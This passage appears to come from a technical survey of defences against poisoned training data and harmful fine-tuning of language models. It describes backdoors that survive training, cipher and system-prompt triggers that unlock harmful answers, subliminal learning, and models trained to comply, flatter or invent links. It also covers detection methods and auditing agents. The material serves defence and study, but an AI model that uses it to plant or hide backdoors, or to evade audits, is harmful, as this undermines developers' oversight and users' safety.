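RL changed these rates by no more than two percentage points. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the session, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose during RL from 6 cases in 100 to 12, which could be chance. These rates come from a single answer per test case. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of producing the malicious command, 32 attempts would produce it at least once in more than 99.9% of cases.

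To explain why some backdoors survive SFT better than others, the researchers looked at how one clean training step changes the backdoor's loss. This is the −log π measure from ordinary SFT, applied to the malicious response, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. In condensed notation:

new loss ≈ old loss − η · (G_b · G_c)

Here η is the learning rate, G_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, G_c is the gradient of the loss on clean data, and the dot is the inner product. Training on clean data also strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. For example, with G_b = (1, 2), G_c = (2, −1.5) and η = 0.1, the inner product is −1, so the backdoor's loss rises by 0.1. The idea is close to co-influence in BRIDGE.

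The formula suggests that a backdoor survives better when its loss starts low and its gradient doesn't conflict with clean training. In experiments that held the gradient conflict roughly constant, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after SFT and the strongest kept up to 95%. The modified backdoor in the table improves on both loss and gradient conflict, and the attacker didn't need to see the developer's data to create it. As with BRIDGE, the formula describes only one small training step, so it can't predict the result of thousands of steps.

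This may partly explain why clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor here but hardly affected the one in *Malice in Agentland*. That backdoor came from data in which a quarter or half of the items were poisoned, and it may have been stronger before the clean fine-tuning. The tasks and the amounts of clean training also differed, and no experiment has compared the two backdoors under the same conditions.

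The coding backdoor made the model noticeably worse at coding. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. Its score stayed near 5% after the developer's SFT and RL, so a buyer who ran an ordinary coding test would have had good reason to reject it. Attackers can sometimes avoid such a large drop. The smaller models that Syros and colleagues poisoned lost only about five to seven percentage points before RL, which then restored much of their ability.

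## Screening the dataset before training

Every screening method relies on an assumption about how planted examples differ from ordinary ones. The planted examples might look harmful, read oddly, repeat one another, or push the model in a direction the developer can measure.

### Content filters and perplexity

Content filters take the least compute of the available checks, and developers often run them already. Some are rules or small classifiers that reject badly written text. Others are guardrail models such as Llama Guard, which flag unsafe requests and answers. Filters process one example at a time, so they work best when the harm is obvious from a single example, such as a detailed answer to a dangerous request.

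*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests filters that developers use to prepare text for general training. It compares three published sets of poisoned data with clean versions of the same data. The share of text that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions, and in some tests more of the poisoned text survived. One quality classifier passed 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text, compared with 11.2% of English web pages from a raw crawl. These filters in large part measure fluency, and corrupted text can be fluent.

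Perplexity measures more precisely how oddly a text reads. If a language model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the last token is instead an out-of-place word with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20. A filter based on perplexity needs only a small language model and one pass over the data. It relies on the attacker's changes making the text less natural.

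Perplexity filters can miss poisoned examples. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) covers poisoned training data that an attacker offers as a way to improve benchmark scores. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, a perplexity filter found 2.8% of the poisoned examples for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fewer than would have been found by flagging 5% of the examples at random. Chaudhari and colleagues also found perplexity no better than chance on reasoning traces.

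BenchDoor also trained a model on the poisoned data and ranked the examples by loss, on the assumption that poisoned answers would be harder to learn. The AUROC was 0.029 on one task and zero on two others, so nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one. Searching for unusually low losses would have worked extremely well. A developer wouldn't know in advance which end of the ranking held the poisoned examples, but could check both.

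### Language models as judges

A language model can judge both what an example means and how it reads. This takes one model call per example, which is cheap for a thousand examples but not for nine million. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a judge on 5,040 harmless maths examples and 100 poisoned ones meant to make a model trained on them leak proprietary training data. The judge assessed each example for relevance, safety, privacy and other qualities. The paper also tests three anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest of the dataset. Most versions of these checks found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect detector scores 1. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned.

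In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on one of their datasets, which raised the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. Neither a keyword filter nor GPT-4o found any sign of this preference in the data. But the team had already used people and language models to remove examples that seemed related to Reagan, so the result mainly shows that a second check of the same kind adds little.

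A judge may do better if it considers the dataset as a whole. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a failing such as flattery or deception significantly more common. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 failings with multiple-choice questions. Leading language models that read 100 examples and predicted the outcome directly did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

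In the researchers' own system, an agent searches the dataset, typically reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and reports any corrupting patterns. A model then uses the report to give two scores, one for how strongly the data encourages the failing in question and one for how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how often the failing appeared after other training runs and how often the model already shows it. On new datasets and stronger models than those used to fit the formula, the AUROC was 0.801. The score for misbehaviour of any kind mattered most, which fits the earlier finding that narrow training can change a model broadly.

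When half the cases were positive, the system was right 69.7% of the time. That is accurate enough to choose which datasets to examine more closely, but not to approve one. Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts to help a classifier remove individual examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. The examples had already passed a moderation filter. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models tested, with one tie, but results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer conversations with GPT-4.1, the misbehaviour score rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

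### Clustering answers that repeat themselves

If a backdoor always produces the same message, the attacker's examples will usually contain that message, so the poisoned answers resemble one another more than clean answers do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, based a method called RFTC on this difference. It has four steps:

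1. A small reference model answers every prompt. A program splits each answer in the dataset into short sentences and checks how many of their two-word sequences also appear in the reference answer. An answer is suspicious if any of its sentences has very little overlap.
2. The program converts each suspicious answer into a list of word weights using TF-IDF, a standard formula that favours words common in one answer but rare in the others.
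3. A clustering algorithm sorts these answers into as many as ten groups with similar weights.
4. The program measures how far the answers in each group lie from the group's centre, on average. It keeps the most spread-out group as clean and deletes the rest.

In its simplest version, TF-IDF multiplies a word's count in each answer by ln(N/n), where N is the total number of answers and n is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 answers, the multiplier is about 3.9 for a word that appears in 20 of them and 0.1 for one that appears in 900. If 20 answers contain the same planted sentence, its unusual words get large weights in all 20, so those answers form a tight group.

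Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, using three kinds of trigger and poisoning 1% to 5% of the examples.

| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attack success without screening | Attack success after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 (translation) | 96.2% to 97.6% | 0% | 90.1% to 91.8% | 0% |
| WMT18 (translation) | 99.7% to 99.8% | 0% | 79.9% to 91.3% | 0% |
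| CoQA (questions) | 95.9% to 98.2% | 0% | 88.0% to 98.7% | 0% |

ONION, an older method that removes one word at a time and checks whether perplexity falls, caught every example with a rare-word trigger. However, it also flagged 58.7% to 85.4% of the clean examples and used about five times as much computation per example as RFTC.

RFTC needs both the reference model and the clustering. On the full IWSLT2017 dataset, the reference model alone flagged 11% to 14% of clean examples. Clustering alone needed more than the 256 gigabytes of memory available, so the researchers tried it on a sample of 10,000. It flagged between 23% and 44% of clean examples when 1% of the data was poisoned, because there were too few poisoned answers to form a distinct group. Using the reference model first removes most of the clean data, which makes the poisoned group easier to find.

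The last step treats only one group as clean, so it can delete data even when there was no attack. On the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, RFTC deleted 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of the examples. This did little harm to the trained models, but a developer can't treat deletions as evidence of poisoning.

The method also works much better for tasks like translation, where good answers share many phrases, than for tasks like writing poetry. Two good poems with the same title may have no phrases in common, so the reference model would make most poems look suspicious. Chen and colleagues list open-ended answers as a limitation. The clustering step works only if the attacker repeats something, and even a repeated name, such as the invented textbook in *Thought-Transfer*, might be lost in a long reasoning trace.

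Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example separately, so their method doesn't need the poisoned examples to form a group. They compute the gradient of the model's output layer for one example and measure how evenly its strength is spread over its 16 strongest directions. If pⱼ is the share of the strength in direction j, the score is:

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

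The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 share it equally. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces a few directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one must also teach the link between the trigger and the planted answer, which spreads the gradient across more directions.

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks, but it also flagged clean ones. Because it caught every poisoned example, its F1 score of 0.715 in one test implies that about 44% of the examples it flagged were clean. The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a seven-billion-parameter model, so screening nine million examples would take between 50 and 125 hours on one processor. All four attacks taught the model to add the same misleading link to its answers, so GradSentry may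 not detect a planted opinion or habit of reasoning as reliably.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They can measure how strongly a dataset pushes a model towards a trait, even when the dataset contains no suspicious or repeated text.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) describes how to extract a persona vector. The researcher chooses a trait, such as flattery, and writes one set of instructions that elicits it and another that suppresses it. The model answers the same questions under both sets. A second model scores the answers, and the researcher keeps only coherent ones that follow the instructions. For each of these, the researcher records the activations at one layer of the model, averaged over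 the answer's tokens. The persona vector v is the average for answers with the trait minus the average for answers without it. The method needs little data, as the paper used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instructions.

The next step is to compare each training answer with what the model would have written by itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for this projection difference:

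projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer in the dataset, y′ is the model's own answer, and a is the average activation over an answer. The dot is the inner product, as before. The figure for a dataset is the average over its examples.

Suppose each answer's activations are just two numbers. Flattering answers average (4, 5) and plain ones average (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose the dataset has three examples.

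| Example | Answer in the dataset | Model's own answer | Difference | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| B | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| C | (3, 0) | (1, 1.5) | (2, −1.5) | 0 |

The average is 0.9, which suggests that training on this dataset would make the model more flattering. Nearly all of that average comes from example A. Example C also differs a lot from the model's own answer, but not in the direction of flattery. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training on a flattering example changes a model little if it would have flattered the user just as much.

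A dataset's average score can hide a few poisoned examples. If ten of 1,000 examples scored 2.6 and the rest scored zero, the average would be only 0.026, so a defender should also look at the highest individual scores.

### How well the projections predict training

Kowal and colleagues credit the original study with showing that persona vectors can identify data that will give a model a chosen persona. They tested this method and three related ones on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, and retrained the model. Its "evil" score fell substantially in every case, whereas training on only the highest-scoring examples raised it.

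A method that also uses gradients gave the best results, but it took 1,170 seconds to process 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference. Leaving out the model's own answers cut the projection difference's time to 57 seconds, but it then no longer accounts for what the model already does. At those speeds, nine million examples would take about four months with the gradient method, 15 days with the full projection difference and six days with the faster version.

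Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, applied the same idea to harmless datasets that weaken a model's safety behaviour. They found that models fine-tuned on such data could still recognise harmful requests but had become more inclined to comply with any request. Their vector therefore runs from refusing to complying, and they extracted it from 100 harmful prompts, each paired with one refusal and one compliant answer. To save time, they used the model's activations at the end of the prompt instead of having it generate its own answer.

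They then ranked two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and trained Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 examples with the highest or lowest scores. The table shows how often the model answered harmful requests afterwards. The rate was 12.75% before training and about 37% after training on 1,000 random examples from either dataset.

| Ranking method | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
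|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 43.75% | 18.75% | 82.5% | 66.75% |
| DataShield | 63.75% | 1.5% | 91.0% | 2.0% |

The Dolly results show the danger of relying on a content filter. Training on the examples that Llama Guard rated safest made the model less safe than training on random ones, whereas training on the examples that DataShield rated safest left it safer than before.

Making a whole dataset safe is harder than choosing its safest thousand examples. When Zhang and colleagues removed the worst 20% of 10,000 Dolly examples and trained on the rest, Llama-3-8B still answered 60% of harmful requests, down from 79% without filtering. Many examples each contributed a little to the damage, so deleting a small subset could not prevent it.

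Persona vectors also require the defender to choose a trait in advance. A vector for flattery might not reveal a fondness for one politician. Wang, Xu and colleagues average the activations over the whole dataset, add this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and see how the answers change, so they don't need to extract a vector for each trait. The method predicted that Qwen3-14B's preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and training raised it to 30%. For Reagan, it got the direction right but predicted only 22%, when the actual figure was 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but the preference fell to 3.4%.

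A defender might do worse in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result. Someone who hadn't yet trained the model couldn't make that choice. The datasets also consisted entirely of biased examples, and mixing in ordinary data would dilute the average. However, the method was fast, taking 449 seconds for the panda dataset, compared with 2,519 for training.

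### Finding what a dataset encourages

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) starts from the data instead of a list of traits. It focuses on the preference pairs in Dolci, a public dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected answer for use in DPO.

Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as religious scripture or a refusal. The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together, and grouped the preference pairs by topic. For each pair i and group of features, they calculated a score uᵢ, which is positive if the features appear more in the preferred answer and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. They then compared each topic with the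 rest of the data:

Δ = average uᵢ within the topic − average uᵢ elsewhere

For example, suppose a refusal feature appears in 30% of preferred answers and 50% of rejected ones in pairs about weapons, but in 10% of both elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.2 − 0 = −0.2, which suggests training on the data would make the model refuse less when the subject is weapons. The comparison with other topics matters because preferred answers might contain more of many features just by being longer.

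To test these predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured which features became more or less common in its answers. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation between groups of features. A second analysis, which looked for changes on particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Its patterns were much rarer, many involving only about 0.1% of the data.

Some of the preference pairs in Dolci encouraged clearly undesirable behaviour. In a number of them, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. Models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before it, but also fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a general increase in compliance. Other pairs encouraged the model to flatter people who proposed speculative physics theories, write questionable fan fiction, recognise benchmark questions, and add links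 to answers on sensitive subjects. Nearly all of the links the model added were invented.

There is no suggestion that anyone planted these examples. They show that a carefully documented public dataset can teach unwanted behaviour by accident, and that a systematic search can find it. The search takes considerable work, though, including training a sparse autoencoder and having someone interpret the groups. The main version also needs two answers to compare, so the researchers built a variant for SFT data, which has only one answer per prompt.

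Finding the examples didn't always solve the problem. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the fan-fiction examples they could identify, DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. The earlier SFT data contained a much larger group of similar examples, so the model had probably learned the behaviour already. For refusals, it worked better to keep the data and change the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ · s

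Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty raised refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently, without a similar rise in refusals of harmless ones.

The team also planted traits, such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the SFT and DPO prompts. Several training methods, including the reward penalty, greatly reduced these traits. But the researchers already had a vector for each trait, so the experiment tested removal, not whether the search would have discovered an unknown trait.

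Developers can sometimes add examples instead of deleting them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes models that had learned to reject true statements, a habit the researchers traced to particular parts of the training data. Removing examples that rejected false statements reduced the habit, and so did adding examples that accepted true ones. Adding examples suits a developer who has found an unwanted pattern in otherwise useful data.

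### When the data passes every check

A clean result from these methods can't prove that a dataset is safe, because of effects such as subliminal learning. *Phantom Transfer* reports datasets whose effect survived even filters that were given an exact description of the attack. It recommends supplementing data checks with audits of the trained model and methods that examine its internals.

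## An auditing agent that examines a whole fine-tuning job

Companies that sell fine-tuning already check for misuse. According to documentation from March 2025, Microsoft screens the customer's data before training and tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes a test of the finished model in 13 categories, such as violence, hate and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

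Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, reported in a January 2024 policy brief that ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking training examples one at a time cannot be enough to protect such a service.

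In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model access to the dataset and to the model before and after fine-tuning. They asked it to investigate the whole job and return a risk score from 0 to 10. They wanted to catch harmful jobs before anyone could deploy the resulting model.

### The auditor's tools and the test jobs

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model with no extra training for the task. It called tools, using each result to choose its next step, until it had enough evidence to give a score. Egler and colleagues kept its instructions general, without hints about particular attacks, so that they would also work on new attacks.

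| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Dataset viewer | Shows the number of training examples, and any one of them on request |
| Dataset summary | Has a smaller model read all the data in chunks of 100 examples and report suspicious ones |
| Model queries | Sends the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models and returns both answers |
| Standard safety test | Sends a model 330 harmful requests and reports how many it answers harmfully |
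| Adapted safety test | Does the same, but lets the auditor change the system prompt, rewrite the requests or decode the answers |
| Python | Runs code, for example to encode a request |

The auditor examined eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones. In two of the harmful jobs, the data paired a special system prompt with harmless answers, and the same prompt later made the model answer harmful requests. Two others taught the model an encoding in which it would answer such requests. One hid ten harmful examples among 990 ordinary ones. The last three used insecure code to test emergent misalignment, insecure code with a trigger to test a backdoor, and number lists from a misaligned teacher model to test subliminal learning. The harmless jobs covered general instructions, helpful answers, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code requested for teaching.

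Egler and colleagues trained all 13 models through OpenAI's service. When they ran the harmful datasets through OpenAI's moderation filter, it flagged nothing in most of them. In the dataset with ten harmful examples, it flagged only ordinary examples.

The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. Each detection rate therefore comes from 160 audits of harmful jobs, and each false positive rate from 100 audits of harmless ones.

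### Finding the condition that brings out the behaviour

General safety tests use harmful requests in ordinary words, which may not trigger the planted behaviour. In one audit, a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of the test requests with the system prompt from its training data, but to only 10% with an ordinary system prompt. The original model gave no harmful answers, even with the prompt from the training data. For a model from another fine-tuning job, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.7% to 31.3% when the auditor added that model's special prompt.

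The dataset helps the auditor because it usually has to include examples of the condition that triggers the harmful behaviour. In one audit, the auditor worked out a code from three training examples, then used it to send a request for dangerous instructions to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model asked for clarification, while the fine-tuned model replied in code. The auditor decoded the reply and found that it was harmful. Neither the encoded training data nor the fine-tuned model's ordinary behaviour would have shown the problem as clearly.

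An auditor without the dataset needs another way to narrow the search. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), for example, compares a fine-tuned model with the original using only their answers and the probabilities of their next words. It starts from a list of possible tasks and assumes that the poisoned task is on it.

Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect, since nothing in the number lists reveals a condition. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.3% of the standard requests and the original model to 5.3%, and the auditor gave the job a score of 6. When the auditor did give this attack a high score, it had often mistaken the terse instructions in the training prompts for an attempt to bypass safeguards. A high score counts as a detection even if the explanation is wrong.

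The backdoored model received some of the highest average scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included material about "sleeper agents". If so, the results for well-known attacks may overstate how well the auditor would recognise a new one.

### More tools did not always help

Egler and colleagues flagged every job whose risk score was at or above a threshold. The table shows the detection rates at three false positive rates, along with the AUROC.

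| Tools available | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Model queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset viewer | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Viewer and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Viewer, queries and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Viewer, queries and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
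| Viewer, queries and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Viewer, queries, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same four tools and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The dataset was the most useful single source of evidence. An auditor that could only question the models did little better than guessing. Letting an auditor with the dataset viewer also query the models lowered the AUROC, perhaps because the auditor also found faults in harmless models. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing agents, similarly reports that tools which work well alone don't always help an agent.

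In the main result, the agent detected 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, using the largest set of tools. At zero false positives, it detected only 6.2% with the same tools, but 45.3% using the smaller set with the adapted test. The smaller set also had the highest AUROC, so it may be better for a provider that wants very few false alarms.

The drop from 56.2% to 6.2% depends on one harmless audit. The headline result used a threshold of 9, which caught 90 of the 160 harmful audits and flagged one of the 100 harmless ones. If the auditor gave only whole-number scores, as its instructions suggest, avoiding that false alarm meant raising the threshold to 10, which only ten harmful audits reached. The other 80 of those 90 scored exactly 9, the same as the harmless one, and a finer scale might have separated them from it.

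The same problem makes Python look more useful than it probably is. Adding it raised the detection rate at 1% false positives from 4.2% to 56.2%, but the AUROC stayed the same and the detection rate at 5% false positives barely changed. A few very high scores on audits of harmless jobs could account for the difference.

### How precise is a 1% false positive rate?

The 1% false positive rate reflects one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless fine-tuning jobs. A standard 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the true rate could be excellent or rather poor. The smaller tool set produced no false alarms, which is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

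Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the 100 audits as independent. The audits covered only five harmless models, and repeated audits of one model are weak evidence of how the auditor would score a different kind of job. If the auditor always flagged a kind of job that makes up 5% of harmless jobs, its false positive rate would be at least 5%. A random sample of five harmless jobs would still have a 77% chance of containing none of that kind.

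The detection rate has a similar weakness, since it averages eight attacks that the researchers chose. With all the tools, the auditor caught every attack at least once, but some much more often than others. A provider whose attackers favoured the attacks that are harder to detect would catch fewer than 56.2%. Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold and the best tool set using the same audits they report, which tends to make the best result look better than it would on new jobs.

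### How many alarms would be right

Even if both rates were exact, the share of correct alarms would depend on how many jobs are harmful. Suppose ten of a provider's 1,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful. At the headline rates, the auditor would catch about 5.6 of them and also flag 1% of the 990 harmless jobs, or 9.9. About 36% of its 15.5 alarms would then be correct.

In general, if p is the share of harmful jobs, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate:

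share of alarms that are right = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

| Harmful jobs per 1,000 | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 36% |
| 50 | 28.1 | 9.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 56.2 | 9.0 | 86% |

In the experiment, 90 of the 91 alarms were right because most audits were of harmful jobs. A commercial service probably receives a much smaller share of harmful jobs, but no provider in these studies reports the figure.

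The uncertainty in the false positive rate matters at least as much. If ten in every 1,000 jobs were harmful, about 95% of alarms would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.03%, but only about 9% at a rate of 5.4%. Both false positive rates are within the confidence interval, so a provider would need to audit many more harmless jobs before it could predict how useful the alarms would be.

If 36% of flagged jobs are attacks, blocking every flagged job automatically would turn away nearly two innocent customers for each attacker. Having a person review the flagged jobs makes more sense, since 15 or 16 reviews per 1,000 jobs is manageable. But reviewers wouldn't see the attacks that the auditor missed, and an attacker may try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker with three attempts would get at least one past the auditor 82% of the time. Banning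 customers after a confirmed attack would make repeated attempts harder.

### When a harmless job really does weaken safety

Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were plainly mistakes. The auditor often rated the protein dataset as risky because it mistook the contents for false medical information.

Egler and colleagues count alarms on two other jobs as false positives because nobody meant to cause harm, but in each case the auditor had found a real change in behaviour. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The model trained on Alpaca's general instructions answered a disguised request for ways to destroy property, which the original model had recognised and refused.

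The insecure code for teaching is a particularly doubtful example of a harmless job, because Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment when questions resembled the training data. An auditor with access to the dataset would try such questions.

Whether an alarm about accidental damage counts as false depends on what the provider is deciding. It is false if the provider is deciding whether to ban a customer, because intent matters there, but the damage may matter more when deciding whether to release the model. Egler and colleagues partly recognise this, since they aim to leave legitimate customers undisturbed except in cases of unintentional harm. A single score from 0 to 10 can't separate intent from damage. An auditor could instead give one score for signs of deliberate attack and another for the loss of safety, although the study didn't test this.

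A sufficiently capable auditor can get harmful answers out of many ordinary models, so it needs to show that fine-tuning made this easier. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the same prompt helps, but one pair of answers could differ by chance. A stronger auditor might therefore catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

### What an audit costs

An audit with the dataset viewer and model queries took about 24 turns over several minutes and cost about $1. The average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so the audit added less than 1% to the cost, but those two tools caught only 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The full set of tools needed for the headline result costs more, though Egler and colleagues don't say how much. For very small jobs, like the one that cost less than $0.20, a $1 audit would cost more than the training.

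In the super-agent approach, ten auditors examine the same job separately. Another auditor then reads their reports, investigates further with access to the full records, and gives the final score. Compared with a single audit using the same two tools, this raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% at zero false positives, and from 20.3% to 50.7% at a 1% false positive rate. Ten auditors are more likely to notice different things, while a single auditor may fixate on a few examples. At the reported price, the ten initial audits would cost about $10, a small amount compared with the $120 cost of a job.

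Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of harmful jobs. Qwen 2.5 72B, an openly available model, gave harmless jobs suitably low scores but was poor at drawing out harmful behaviour. The researchers tried to mislead the auditor through the dataset and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

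### Later methods and use by providers

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to make the fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They train hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, then train a single adapter that makes all of them report their behaviours. A provider can attach this adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same model and ask that version about its behaviour, without the customer's dataset.

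The adapter was tested on nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B that answered harmful requests only in code. Another model condensed the answers about each version into five likely behaviours, and a test counted as a success if any of the five was correct. The method succeeded in 57.8% of tests on average, and at least once for seven of the nine versions. The reports mentioned the loss of refusals but never the code.

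The 57.8% and the auditing agent's 56.2% measure different things. For the 57.8%, all nine models were harmful, and the method had five guesses at what was wrong. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often invents behaviours for models that have none, so a provider couldn't take every report as a sign of harm. Building the adapter is also expensive because it requires training so many models, although the provider can then reuse it for many jobs.

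Two other methods could give an auditing agent better evidence. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small part of a model on a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it faster, so the auditor doesn't need to know which prompt brings it out. *CANARY* (2026) looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in a model's activations, without generating any answers. Egler and colleagues suggested giving their agent access to the model's internals, but they tested it only with prompts and answers.

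Monitoring can continue after deployment. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations while the model answers customers. The paper recommends combining its benchmark for cipher attacks with other safety tests.

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Egler and colleagues tested. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start jobs from 6 January 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models, which it will do on 14 January for the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the study. Microsoft announced in early 2026 that it would continue to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4o after OpenAI stopped.

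Thinking Machines, the company where Schulman works, also runs a fine-tuning service. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that a provider hosting the service can monitor use, maintain safeguards and withdraw access, but can do none of these once anyone can download the model. The company's *Service Terms of Use* allow it to monitor customers by automated or manual review but do not require it to. Neither document mentions an auditing agent, and no provider seems to have announced that it uses one.

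## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested could examine only training data, prompts and answers. A provider with both the original and the fine-tuned model can also compare what happens inside them, as can anyone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model. This comparison doesn't require the training data.

### What remains after subtraction

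An auditor can run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer and token. Much of each model's activations reflects the text itself. Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's cancels most of that and leaves the change that fine-tuning made.

For example, suppose each activation is just two numbers. On a sentence about football, the original model has (2, 1) and the fine-tuned model has (2.5, 3), a difference of (0.5, 2). On a sentence about tax, they have (−1, 4) and (−0.4, 5.8), a difference of (0.6, 1.8). The two differences are nearly the same. A similar shift across unrelated texts suggests that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in one general direction, which may correspond to the subject of the training. If the model was fine-tuned only on documents about cakes, its activations may shift slightly towards cakes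 even when it reads about football.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 10,000 passages of ordinary text and ran the first five tokens of each through both models. They then averaged the difference at each position, using the middle layer:

δⱼ = average over x of [h_tuned(x, j) − h_original(x, j)]

Here x is a passage, j is the token's position, and h is the list of activations. Each model has to process only 50,000 tokens. The early positions were generally the most informative, although the best position varied between models.

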